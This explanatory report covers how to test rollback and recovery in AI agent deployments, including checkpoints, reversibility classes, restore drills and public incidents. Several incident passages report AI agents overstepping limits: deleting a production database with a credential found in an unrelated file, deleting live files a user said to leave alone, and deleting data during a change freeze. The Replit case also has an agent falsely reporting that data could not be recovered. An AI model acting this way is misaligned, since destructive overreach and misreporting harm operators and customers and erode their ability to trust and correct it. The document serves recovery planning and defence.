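# Testing that rollback and recovery work in AI deployments

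## What rollback and recovery mean when the system is an AI agent

Recovery means returning a system to a correct state after a fault, an attack or a mistake. Organisations have long planned for it with backups, spare machines and written procedures. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database client, a command shell or an email account. There is more to recover with an agent, because it keeps its own records and also changes things outside itself. Many teams give an agent write access on the assumption that people can undo its mistakes, and recovery testing is how they check that assumption in advance.

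In a hypothetical example, an online shop's engineers move their support agent to a newer model on a Tuesday morning, lengthen its prompt and give it permission to issue refunds. At 14:10 a manager approves the agent's proposal to refund late orders automatically. The agent edits the refund rules file and gets a date comparison wrong. Over the next two hours it marks 3,000 on-time orders as late in the database, refunds 400 of them and emails those 400 customers. It also posts a debugging log to a public forum, exposing a working access key for the shop's payment account. Someone in finance notices at 16:30.

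### Four things that may need recovery

The engineers can go back to the old model version if they kept it or the vendor still serves it. They can restore the agent's configuration (its prompts, tools and permissions) from Monday's copy. They can also rewind the agent's state, which means its conversation, its queued steps and the memory it keeps between sessions, which now contains a note that those 3,000 orders were late. That leaves the outside world, which here means the orders table, the payments, the customers' inboxes and the forum.

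Rollback means returning a system, or part of it, to an earlier recorded state, as the engineers do when they go back to the old model or to Monday's prompt. Restoring means rebuilding data or a service from a stored copy, as they would with the orders table. Recovering one layer does little to repair the others. Going back to the old model does not reverse the 400 refunds, and correcting the orders table leaves the false note in the agent's memory, so the agent may act on it again tomorrow.

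Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) formally separate the last two layers in *Revisable by Design*, a theory of agents whose users change their instructions halfway through a task. They write the agent's state at time *t* as a pair (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). *E* is the epistemic state, meaning the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, and *W* is the set of changes that its actions have made to its environment. They say that *E* can always be rolled back by cutting the context short, but that whether *W* can be rolled back depends on the action. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting an agent's beliefs does not undo its changes to the environment. The claim that *E* can always be rolled back is too strong for a deployed agent, because its beliefs may sit in several stores and most recovery tools reach only some of them.

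### Checkpoints and the recovery boundary

A checkpoint is a record of an agent's state from which it can later resume. The recovery boundary is the set of things that a checkpoint or backup restores; everything outside it stays as it is. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems and found that the boundary was either the state of the agent framework, the files in the agent's workspace, or the whole machine the agent runs on.

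| System | What a checkpoint brings back | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Workflow state: messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | Files and running programs |
| Hermes | Project files; rollback also undoes the latest conversation turn | Most of the conversation, running programs, files over 10 MB |
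| Cline | Workspace files, task history or both, as the user chooses | Running programs, files outside the workspace |
| E2B | The sandbox's files and memory, including running processes | Everything outside the sandbox |

In all five, the outside world belongs in the right-hand column too. Wu and colleagues use a small model to show this. Let *P* be the set of the agent's components and *K* the subset that the checkpoint covers, called the recovery boundary. After a rollback, the components in *K* return to their old state, the remaining components have whatever state they are in, and the outside world stays as it was at the moment of rollback. Even a checkpoint that covers every component (*K* = *P*) does not restore payments, mailboxes or remote databases. If the shop rewinds its agent to 14:00, the agent has no record of any refund, but 400 customers still have the money. *ACRFence* (2026)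 identifies this as a case of the output commit problem, which is much older than language models.

Rollback can also cover less than users expect within a single folder. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a secondary guide to Anthropic's coding agent, the rewind command does not restore files that only shell commands changed, or undo most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). OpenDev, another coding agent, keeps an undo log that stores each file's content before the agent's tools change it. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), this log cannot capture the side effects of shell commands, such as a package installer rewriting a file.

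### How much loss, and how long

Organisations set two targets for recovery. The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent work, measured in time, an organisation accepts losing. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time that recovery may take. Definitions vary a little. *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data after an outage, wording taken from the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* by Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010). *Recovery Point Objective (RPO)*, from Virginia's state IT agency VITA, lists both that definition and the one based on a tolerable period of loss. NIST's *RTO* sets the limit at the point where a longer recovery would start to harm the organisation's mission. *Recovery Time Objective*, from the storage industry association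 SNIA, measures the time until applications reach a "correct operational state", so under that definition the time spent checking the result counts.

After an outage, the newest backup is usually the right one to restore, but after a harmful change, it may contain the damage. Suppose the shop has an RPO of one hour and backs up its database every hour. If the 15:00 and 16:00 backups both contain wrongly marked orders, the last clean copy is from 14:00. Restoring it at 16:30 loses two and a half hours of real customers' orders, even though every backup ran on schedule. Unless the team can identify the agent's changes and reverse only those, the loss depends on how long the mistake went unnoticed.

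### Compensating actions

Restoring a backup doesn't bring back refunded money, so the shop needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an effect that can't be undone. Because the agent refunded people wrongly, the shop has to charge them again and send a correcting email. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensation in agents to the saga pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. SagaLLM, a system based on that pattern, generates a compensating action for each step while it builds the workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if the workflow fails.

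The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that undoing external effects is the rarest form of rollback and depends on records made at the time of acting. The shop therefore needs the identifiers of all 400 refunds. If the agent's log is incomplete, the shop must fall back on reconciliation, which means asking the payment company what happened and correcting its own record to match. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rollback in Planarian, a research system that replays recorded compensations, also depends on those compensations existing and succeeding.

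Products have barely started to do this. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) graded the public evidence on 38 agent runtimes and coding harnesses (a harness is the software that runs a model's loop and its tools). Only two had anything resembling compensation, and both clean up only the framework's own writes when a later step fails.

### Classes of action by how far people can undo them

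Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. In their notation, exec(*a*) means carrying out action *a*, ∘ joins two actions so that the right-hand one runs first, ≡ means "has the same effect as", and id is the action that changes nothing.

- No effect: the action leaves *W* alone, as reading a file does. The formula is exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*).
- Exactly reversible: an inverse *a*⁻¹ exists such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id. Creating a file and then deleting it is their example.
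- Compensable: no exact inverse exists, but some action comp(*a*) leaves *W* in a state that is acceptable under the new instructions. One can cancel a booked ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible: no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive, as when someone deletes unique data that has no backup.

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", but that term can confuse readers, and "no effect" is a safer name. An idempotent action has the same effect whether it is carried out once or several times, which is all their formula requires. Marking an order as late, for example, meets that requirement but still changes the database.

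The paper derives a proposition about the cost of undoing an action that conflicts with what the user now wants. The cost is zero if the action had no effect, and equals the cost of the inverse action if it is reversible. A compensable action always has a positive cost, and after an irreversible one, what the user now wants cannot be fully satisfied. The proof is short because each case follows from the definitions. Once the action has happened, a better model or planner cannot lower these costs, but better tools can, such as an interface that offers cancellation. The experiments used simulated tools that already had class labels, so they did not test how well anyone can label real ones.

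*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies a registry of 536 real tools by how recoverable their effects are. It adds a "hard to recover" class between compensable and irreversible, for cases in which recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. It also sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the prior state in full; the agent or person responsible already has the authority to write it back without another person's help; and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. In the draft labels, 203 tools have some effect, and 115 of those are irreversible. The labels are shaky because when one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the rest were more severe.

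The shop's four kinds of damage fall in different places.

The file edit is exactly reversible if an earlier copy exists, which is a reason to save one before each risky action. Parallax, a design for agents, makes this a principle, called reversible execution. But a colleague may have edited the same file since the agent did. When Waghmare and Sufi tested this case with four small text files, restoring the whole earlier file erased the colleague's paragraph every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, but a person had to decide when both had changed the same line.

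The refunds are compensable at best. Zhai and colleagues count a settled financial transaction as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi use "compensable" only when the cost is bounded and knowable. Some of the 400 customers will refuse to pay again or have closed their cards, and the shop cannot know how many, so "hard to recover" seems the more accurate label.

The two schemes disagree about a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the sender can issue a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. They differ on whether the reader's knowledge is part of the state that needs recovery. A correction is probably enough if the email gave a wrong delivery date, but nothing will fix an email that gave one customer's address to another. Anyone who wants to promise a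 limit on harm should take the stricter view unless the content is known to be harmless.

The leak of the access key is irreversible under either scheme. The shop should cancel the key at once and issue a new one. This prevents further use of the leaked key, but it can't recall copies of anything a stranger read with it before then.

### The recovery sequence

Recovery has six steps: detect the harm, stop it, choose a recovery point, restore, verify, and resume. Any step can fail even when the other five work.

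Detection failed for over two hours at the shop. Stopping can fail if the engineers shut down the agent but the refunds it has already queued keep going through. Stopping also doesn't have to mean a full shutdown. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists pausing the agent and narrowing its permissions among the ways to intervene. For the shop, the quickest move may be to withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds.

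The choice of recovery point deserves more attention. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the newest saved state from the newest state that current evidence supports reusing. In its example, checkpoint A holds an approved version of a document, and checkpoint B holds a later experimental edit that failed a required check. A system that restores the newest checkpoint picks B. In the paper's tests with real files, an agent could restore a rejected version exactly, repair it afterwards and finish with a valid document, so neither comparing bytes nor checking the final result revealed the bad choice. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules for what was acceptable, but the shop has no such rules and must work out for itself that the 14:00 state is clean and the 15:00 state is not.

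Restoring fails when the backup is missing, damaged or incomplete. Verification should catch this, and it has to happen before the agent acts again. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, lets the model act only after checks on recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) have passed. Comparing the database with the old state is not enough for the shop, because a database identical to the 14:00 copy would pass but lack every order placed since. The team has to confirm that the wrong marks are gone and that legitimate later work is still there.

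Restoring an agent's state and deciding whether to resume it are separate steps. Zhang and Liu point out that even a sound checkpoint may offer no safe next action, because an approval has expired or a retry might repeat an operation that already took effect. If the shop restores its database perfectly but restarts the agent with the same faulty rule file, the refunds will begin again.

Public reports give some reason to doubt that these steps will work if they haven't been tested. Hapuarachchi collected 128 reports of recovery mechanisms in real use and counted 19 full recoveries, 54 partial recoveries, 45 failures and 10 unclear outcomes. Resuming from a checkpoint fully succeeded in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. Most of the evidence comes from complaints on GitHub, where people write when something breaks, so these counts can't be used as failure rates.

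Four kinds of test can find such faults earlier. In a restore drill, staff restore from real backups and check the result. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure to see how the system responds, for example by killing the agent after it issues a refund but before the refund is recorded. On a game day, staff respond on a set date to a failure that colleagues have staged or caused, which tests the people and the instructions as well as the software. In an adversarial rehearsal, the team tries to complete a recovery while an agent, or a person playing its part, works against it, for instance by deleting backups.

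## How recovery fails when nobody has tested it

A backup that nobody can restore looks much like a good one until someone tries to use it, and in an organisation that runs no tests, that happens during an emergency. Public accounts of such emergencies show six faults: the backup job has been failing silently, the copy disappears along with the original, the copy is too old, the restore takes too long, the recovery tools need the system that is down, or nobody can tell whether recovery is possible.

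### The backup job fails silently

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab accidentally deleted most of the main database for the company's website, GitLab.com, where programmers store and discuss code. The incident did not involve AI, but few companies have published as full an account of a failed recovery as GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017).

The site kept its database on one primary server, and a standby server continuously copied the primary's changes. That evening heavy load, partly from spam, made the standby fall so far behind that engineers had to rebuild it by hand, emptying its data directory and copying everything across again. The copying tool hung and printed nothing useful. This was normal, because the tool waits silently until the primary starts sending, but GitLab's written instructions did not make this clear and the colleague who knew it was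 absent. At about 23:30 UTC an engineer suspected that leftover files were causing the trouble and went to wipe the standby's directory again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two. GitLab (2017), in its first account of the incident, reported that about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained.

On paper, GitLab had four ways to get data back.

| Method | Intended use | State that night |
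|---|---|---|
| Daily database export to Amazon's cloud storage | Standard backup | Storage empty |
| Daily disk snapshot, loaded onto test servers | Realistic test data | Working; the scheduled copy was almost 24 hours old, and an engineer had made another about six hours before |
| Daily snapshots of cloud disks | Replacing a failed disk | Never switched on for the database servers |
| Replication to the standby | Taking over if the primary fails | Standby already wiped |

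The exports in the first row failed because the export program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so the program stopped with an error each time. GitLab's software package chose the version by looking for database files on the machine where it ran. The export job ran on an application server that had no such files, so the package defaulted to 9.2. Each failure triggered an email, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab also deleted old exports automatically, which is probably why the storage didn't contain even an outdated copy.

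GitLab had left the cloud disk snapshots off because it assumed that its other backups, which it did not test regularly, were sufficient. The company concluded that nobody had tested them regularly because the backup procedure had no owner responsible for testing it.

A failed backup also figures in a disputed story from October 2026, often told as a case of an AI agent destroying a television series. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relays a claim by unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company gave an AI agent access to the server holding the finished season of *The Challenge*, and that the agent deleted it beyond recovery. The broadcaster, TV4, denies this. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, and its programme director blamed a failed backup. The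 production company, Mastiff, declined to comment, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, so the denial rests on TV4's word. Both sides agree that the edit is gone. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027. TV4 has not explained why the backup failed or whether anyone knew beforehand.

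### The restore takes too long

GitLab's engineers had only the snapshots meant for testing. One had been taken six hours earlier because a colleague wanted fresh data to try out a load-balancing tool. Without it, the site would have lost almost a full day of data.

The test servers used cheap disks that the cloud provider limited to about 60 megabits per second, so copying the data back to the production server took around 18 hours, nearly the whole outage. The copy also lacked webhooks (settings that notify other systems when something happens), which GitLab removes from its test data so that tests can't trigger real notifications. Engineers had to build a second database from the original snapshot to recover them. They also moved every ID counter in the database forward by 100,000 so that new records could not reuse a lost record's ID. Otherwise, a new project could have received the ID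 of a lost project that people had linked to the evening before.

By about 18:00 on 1 February, GitLab had restored the database to its state at 17:20 the previous day. It estimates that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was stored on other servers and survived, and GitLab used it to recreate some of the lost projects without their discussions.

GitLab was lucky to lose only six hours of work, less than one would expect with daily backups. It would have found the storage empty if it had tried to restore from the standard export on any ordinary working day. Testing the path the engineers actually used would have shown that recovery took 18 hours, although nobody had planned to use that path.

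GitLab put automated restore tests and an owner for data durability on its list of repairs. According to its handbook, an automated job now restores the site's databases every day and runs queries on them, and another restores a randomly chosen snapshot of code storage every hour. Recovery is still not routine. GitLab's *Incident review* (2026) describes a March 2026 outage that got worse when engineers rebooted a slow storage server and it failed to reconnect its data disk. They then had to choose between repairing the file system and restoring a snapshot, with little confidence in either until the server was running again. They repaired the file system, and the service came back. Hourly tests can show that snapshots restore, but the engineers still had to decide whether restoring one was better than attempting the repair.

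### The copy shares the fate of the original

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. In a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the production database with one call to Railway's programming interface (API), which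 Crane says took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted PocketOS's volume backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Backups stored this way help after a bad edit to the database, which leaves the volume in place, but not after someone deletes the volume.

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the command and the token's excessive permissions. It adds that people who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately. A tester who deleted a volume in the dashboard and then restored it would have recorded a pass without testing the API, which the agent used. Agents often work through APIs and command shells where people would use a dashboard, so a test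 of undo has to start from the interface that the agent can reach. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer, which many reports called a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The command itself is firmer evidence than this answer, because a language model composes such explanations after the event and they may not match what led it to issue the command.

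A smaller case from September 2026 has the same structure, though it rests on one Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's retelling, *'I broke something'*, a developer asked an agent to repair some software in copied folders and leave the working files alone. The copies contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files. It also destroyed the stored contents of Git, the version history that many programmers rely on for recovery, because they were on the same machine. Git's index survived, so the developer could still list thousands of file names, but not recover the files' contents. Checking only that the list was complete would not have revealed the loss.

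A copy may be separate enough to survive one kind of failure but not another. GitLab's standby was a different machine and would have survived a disk failure, but repairing replication meant wiping it. PocketOS's backups would have survived a faulty database update. For an agent, it helps to list everything it could delete with its own credentials or with any it can read in files, and to count only copies outside that list as backups. The list would be longer for an agent that deliberately attacks backups.

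### The copy is too old

The newest copy Crane could find on his own was three months old. He restored it successfully, but three months of bookings and new accounts were missing. When people arrived at rental counters on Saturday morning to collect cars, the firms had no record of who they were.

Crane spent the day working with his customers to reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although Stripe was still charging them every month. The restore had taken the database back three months but had not changed Stripe's records, which lay outside the recovery boundary.

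This copy would have passed a test that checked only whether it loaded. The tester also has to compare the copy's age with the recovery point objective, and three months is a long time for a business that takes reservations every day. Crane does not explain why he had no newer copy outside Railway. He may have trusted Railway's volume backups.

### Nobody knows whether recovery is possible

Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway did recover it, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane so on Sunday.

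Reports disagree about how much data was recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that a three-month gap remained after Railway's restoration. Both companies contradict this. Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his message. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". The gap therefore existed over the weekend and closed on Sunday, and The Deep Dive probably took it from Crane's first post. Only Railway says that nothing is missing, since Crane's message confirms the recovery but does not list what was recovered. Customers must also have entered some bookings into the old copy over the weekend, and Abdelwahab does not mention how anyone merged them.

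The data came back because Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who set up no backups themselves. The agent's call had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). But Crane says he had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion on Friday. Recovery took about two days from that alert, nearly all of it spent finding out whether recovery was possible and reaching someone who could do it. PocketOS could have found out beforehand whether Railway could recover a deleted volume by deleting a worthless one through the API and asking Railway to restore it.

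An agent can make this uncertainty worse by giving a wrong answer about whether data can be recovered. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and said that the company had backups and a one-click restore. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up data he could still recover. A false assurance that a backup exists would be more dangerous, because it might persuade someone to approve a deletion.

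### The recovery tools depend on the failed system

On 4 October 2021 Facebook was unreachable for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, explained the next day that a maintenance command had disconnected its data centres from one another. Its name servers, which tell other computers where to find Facebook, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, and they did. Many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate relied on the same name servers. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook had long run large exercises to prepare for failures, but none had simulated losing the whole network connecting its data centres.

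GitLab had a mild form of the problem during an outage in 2017. It used GitLab.com to develop GitLab, so its staff could not file issues there during the outage. The company published its notice to users through a separate private installation that it kept for sensitive work. Its public monitoring page also failed because too many people visited it.

Teams that let an agent run their restores similarly depend on that agent. If it caused the damage, they will shut it down first, and someone will then have to restore the system by hand. A rehearsal with the agent switched off would show whether anyone can still do that.

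### Evidence from larger samples

Single incidents show that a fault can happen. Two studies of cloud software cover many failures, but both predate AI agents, so their evidence applies to the systems that agents run on, not to agents themselves.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They called 48 of these catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the software had mishandled an error that need not have been fatal (Yuan and colleagues, 2015, a shorter article of the same title).

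Error-handling code is a small recovery procedure inside a program. When a disk write fails or another machine stops responding, it retries, gives up or carries on without that machine. Developers see it run far less often than the normal path, so it can stay broken for years in the same way as GitLab's export job. Some of the handlers in the study were empty, and others contained only a developer's note to finish them later. Yuan and colleagues wrote Aspirator, a program that looks for such obvious mistakes without running the software. It found 143 new bugs and bad practices that developers later fixed or confirmed.

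Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures in their study. According to the paper's abstract, almost all failures in the sample could be reproduced with three or fewer machines, although these systems often run on thousands. The sequence of events is harder to reproduce, because most failures needed several inputs in a particular order. A small test setup can therefore expose many faults, provided that someone causes the errors on purpose.

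In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi and colleagues (2016) used 1,247 news reports and public postmortems to study why internet services with spare components everywhere still go down. The reports covered 597 unplanned outages at 32 services between 2009 and 2015. They concluded that a spare helps only if the failure is detected, the switch to the spare succeeds, and the spare itself is in working order. For each of these steps, they found outages in which it had failed. GitLab's outage fits the pattern because the company had just emptied its standby.

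### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Failed recoveries are more likely to be written about than successful ones, so a count of public stories would show mostly failures, whatever the true rate. Crane wrote his post, which drew more than 6.8 million views, because his data seemed to be lost. If Railway had restored the volume within a minute, he would have had little reason to write it. GitLab's automated jobs perform more than 9,000 test restores a year if they run to schedule, and none of those restores makes the news.

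Other omissions lower the count of failures. Companies have reasons not to disclose lost data, and a broken backup that nobody needs goes unreported. If GitLab's engineer had typed the command on the right server, the export job would have kept failing and no outsider would have heard of it. Public incidents thus overstate how often attempted recoveries fail, but they miss most of the backups that would fail if someone tried them.

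The two studies reduce this problem but do not remove it. Yuan and colleagues sampled at random, but only from failures that users had reported. They found that 92% of the reported catastrophes involved bad error handling, which does not mean that 92% of badly handled errors end in catastrophe. Most badly handled errors may do no visible harm. Gunawi and colleagues worked from headlines and published postmortems, so short outages and those a provider never explained are likely to be missing or described in little detail.

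Incidents are still a good guide to what to test. GitLab's is a reason to open the backup storage and restore what is in it, and PocketOS's is a reason to delete something through the agent's own interface and time how long it takes to recover. But calculating a failure rate requires a record of every attempt, including the successes nobody would think to publish, and an organisation can get that record only by running the tests itself.

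## Restore drills: bringing back data, configuration and models

Restore drills find latent faults, defects in a standby system that stay hidden until someone tests or needs the system. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, compares these faults to a dead light bulb, which has often failed before anyone flicks the switch and notices. Google trusts only a recovery run from start to finish, because parts of the process can break even after a recent success.

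### Running a drill

The team first writes down what would count as success. NIST's contingency-planning guide calls for explicit objectives and success criteria for each test. For the online shop, success might mean having the orders database running again within four hours, with data at most an hour out of date. Without criteria, people tend to accept whatever the restore produces.

Next, the team picks a backup at random from all those it keeps. In Google's study of 19 data recoveries, the most common cause of visible data loss was a software bug that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest cases came to light weeks or months after the bug's release, so engineers needed old copies, which a test of only last night's backup would not cover.

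Old backups can be hard to restore. The application's database layout may have changed since March, so that today's software cannot use March's backup. Many organisations also make incremental backups, which store only what has changed since the previous backup. Google gives the example of a three-year-old full backup followed by daily increments. A full restore then has to process more than 1,000 backups in order, and any of them can fail.

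The team restores the chosen backup on machines that cannot reach the live system. Isolation is especially important when the backup includes an agent's queued work. A copy of the shop's system might hold pending refunds and a working payment key, in which case it would start issuing the refunds as soon as it ran. The team therefore connects the copy to the payment company's test mode and blocks outgoing email.

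Staff should use only the credentials that would survive the incident they are rehearsing. After the shop's incident, engineers would cancel every key the agent could read, so the drill must work without them. An engineer whose laptop is still logged in to the backup storage can pass a drill using access they would not have in a real incident. The keys needed to decrypt the backups must also survive. NIST advises organisations to keep encryption keys separate from the backups but within reach, and a drill will soon show if the only copy of a key was on the server that failed.

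A restore drill will find more gaps in the instructions if the person running it did not build the backup system. NIST wants recovery plans that someone unfamiliar with the system can follow. It also wants staff trained to manage without the plan, which may be unavailable for the first few hours.

The team then checks the restored system at three levels:

- Files: the backup is not empty, its hash matches the one recorded when the job ran, and the database loads it without errors.
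- Records: the data agree with one another. Every refund points to an order that exists, for instance. Google Drive regularly runs a check of this kind, comparing the contents of files with the folder listings.
- Application: staff can do ordinary work. They log in, find an order, place a new one and refund it in test mode. NIST also includes security controls, so they should confirm that someone without permission still cannot issue a refund.

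The middle level is the hardest when an application keeps its data in several stores with separate backups. Google describes a service that keeps large files in one store and their descriptions in another. After a partial restore, engineers may have to match restored files with live descriptions, or live files with restored descriptions. The shop has the same problem with its orders database and its agent's memory. If their backups ran at different times, the memory may include an order that is missing from the restored database.

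Google warns that engineers abandon checks that are so strict that harmless changes set them off. It recommends checking only properties whose failure would devastate users. That may be too lenient where an agent acts on the data. For example, wrongly marking an order "late" does little damage by itself, but the shop's agent pays out money because of it.

The drill should also measure data loss and recovery time. Data loss is the gap between the newest good record in the restored copy and the moment of the imagined failure. The team compares this gap with its RPO. Counting the missing orders also helps, because an hour lost on a Saturday afternoon does more harm than an hour lost overnight. Along with the recovery time, the team records when each step began and ended.

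Finally, the team records what failed, assigns each repair to someone and reruns the failed part of the drill after the repair. NIST calls this record an after-action report. The team also deletes the restored copy, because it contains real customer data.

Google automates as much of its recovery testing as it can, because it found that people don't run manual tests thoroughly or often enough. It also sets an alarm that goes off when a recovery test stops reporting success. Such an alarm would have caught a backup job like GitLab's, which kept failing without anyone noticing.

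### How long a restore takes

Suppose the shop's database has grown to 2 TB, its storage can copy 200 MB per second and its RTO is four hours. The copy takes

2,000,000 MB ÷ 200 MB/s = 10,000 s ≈ 2 h 47 min.

This appears to leave more than an hour to spare. A drill gives a different answer because it times the other steps too.

| Step | Time taken | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to restore, and to which moment | 1 h | 1 h |
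| Copy the backup | 2 h 47 min | 3 h 47 min |
| Replay the log | 40 min | 4 h 27 min |
| Check the result | 1 h | 5 h 27 min |

Replaying the log means reapplying the changes that the database recorded after the backup, up to a chosen moment. The shop can stop just before the agent's first wrong change and keep the orders that arrived between the backup and that change. Replaying takes 40 minutes, which an estimate based on copy speed alone would leave out.

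The shop misses its target by 1 h 27 min. Doubling the storage speed to 400 MB/s would cut the total to 4 h 3 min, still 3 minutes over. The other three steps take 2 h 40 min, leaving 1 h 20 min for the copy, so the storage would need to run at about 417 MB/s. It would be cheaper to shorten the first hour by agreeing in advance who chooses the recovery point and what evidence they need.

Even 5 h 27 min excludes the time needed to notice a failure and the work that remains after the system is back. A drill usually starts when someone announces it, whereas the shop took more than two hours to notice the real mistake. NIST says that the RTO must normally be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, the longest interruption that the organisation will accept for a business process, because staff need time to reprocess data. The shop's staff would have to re-enter lost orders and contact customers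 about refunds.

### Gmail's restore from tape

On 27 February 2011, about 0.02% of Gmail's users found their accounts empty. Treynor (2011), in *Gmail back soon for everyone*, blamed a bug in a storage software update, which had deleted several copies of their mail. Google stopped the release and went back to the old software, but that did not bring back the messages. Google restored them from tapes, which were offline and so unaffected by the bug.

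Google had never restored live customer data from these tapes on a large scale, but its staff had simulated such a restore many times. By Google's account, the simulations let staff estimate how long the job would take, and they recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time and the remaining accounts within several hours of it. The chapter does not give the estimate.

According to slides from the software conference QCon New York, a tape drive read about 120 MB per second and needed about two hours per tape, and the whole restore came to 400,000 drive-hours. Finishing in two days would require about 8,000 drives running at once, more than any one room could hold. A drill that restored a single mailbox would have shown that the tapes were readable, but not that Google could read so many of them in time.

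The slides give a duration of less than two days, while Google's chapter refers to four. Treynor's updates explain most of the difference. By 12:20 on 1 March, about 42 hours after Gmail began failing to deliver the affected users' mail, Google had read the data off the tapes. It still had to process the data and move it into mailboxes. Most affected users did not have normal service until late the next evening, so for them recovery took about 77 hours. Messages sent to them during the first 20 hours probably never arrived, so no backup contained them. The senders received failure notices and could resend them.

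The next large restore did not run to schedule, even though the tape team had taken part in Google's annual disaster exercise a few weeks before. In early 2012 a faulty deletion program removed about 600,000 audio tracks from Google Music, affecting 21,000 users, and engineers found the cause only a month after the program first ran. The tape team knew from disaster exercises that loading thousands of tapes by hand was hundreds of times faster than using the vendor's robots.

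The team estimated two days, but users waited almost seven for the tracks that were on tape. An unrelated emergency occupied the music engineers for two days, 17 tapes were bad, and a vendor left 1,862 of the 5,337 tapes out of the delivery. A drill that recalls a handful of tapes does not test how a vendor will handle an order for 5,000. About 161,000 tracks were not on tape because the program had deleted them before their first backup. Google replaced most of these from its shop and asked users' devices to upload the rest again.

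### Restoring an agent's configuration as one set

Engineers have to restore an agent's prompt, tools, permissions and schedules together, because each depends on the others. Suppose a shop makes three changes on Tuesday: it adds refund instructions to its agent's prompt, gives the agent permission to issue refunds, and schedules a job that starts the agent every hour. If engineers restore only Monday's prompt, the agent can still issue refunds but has no instructions about when to do so. If they restore only Monday's permissions, the agent has instructions to refund customers but can't, and may tell them that the money is on its way. In either case, the hourly job would keep starting the agent.

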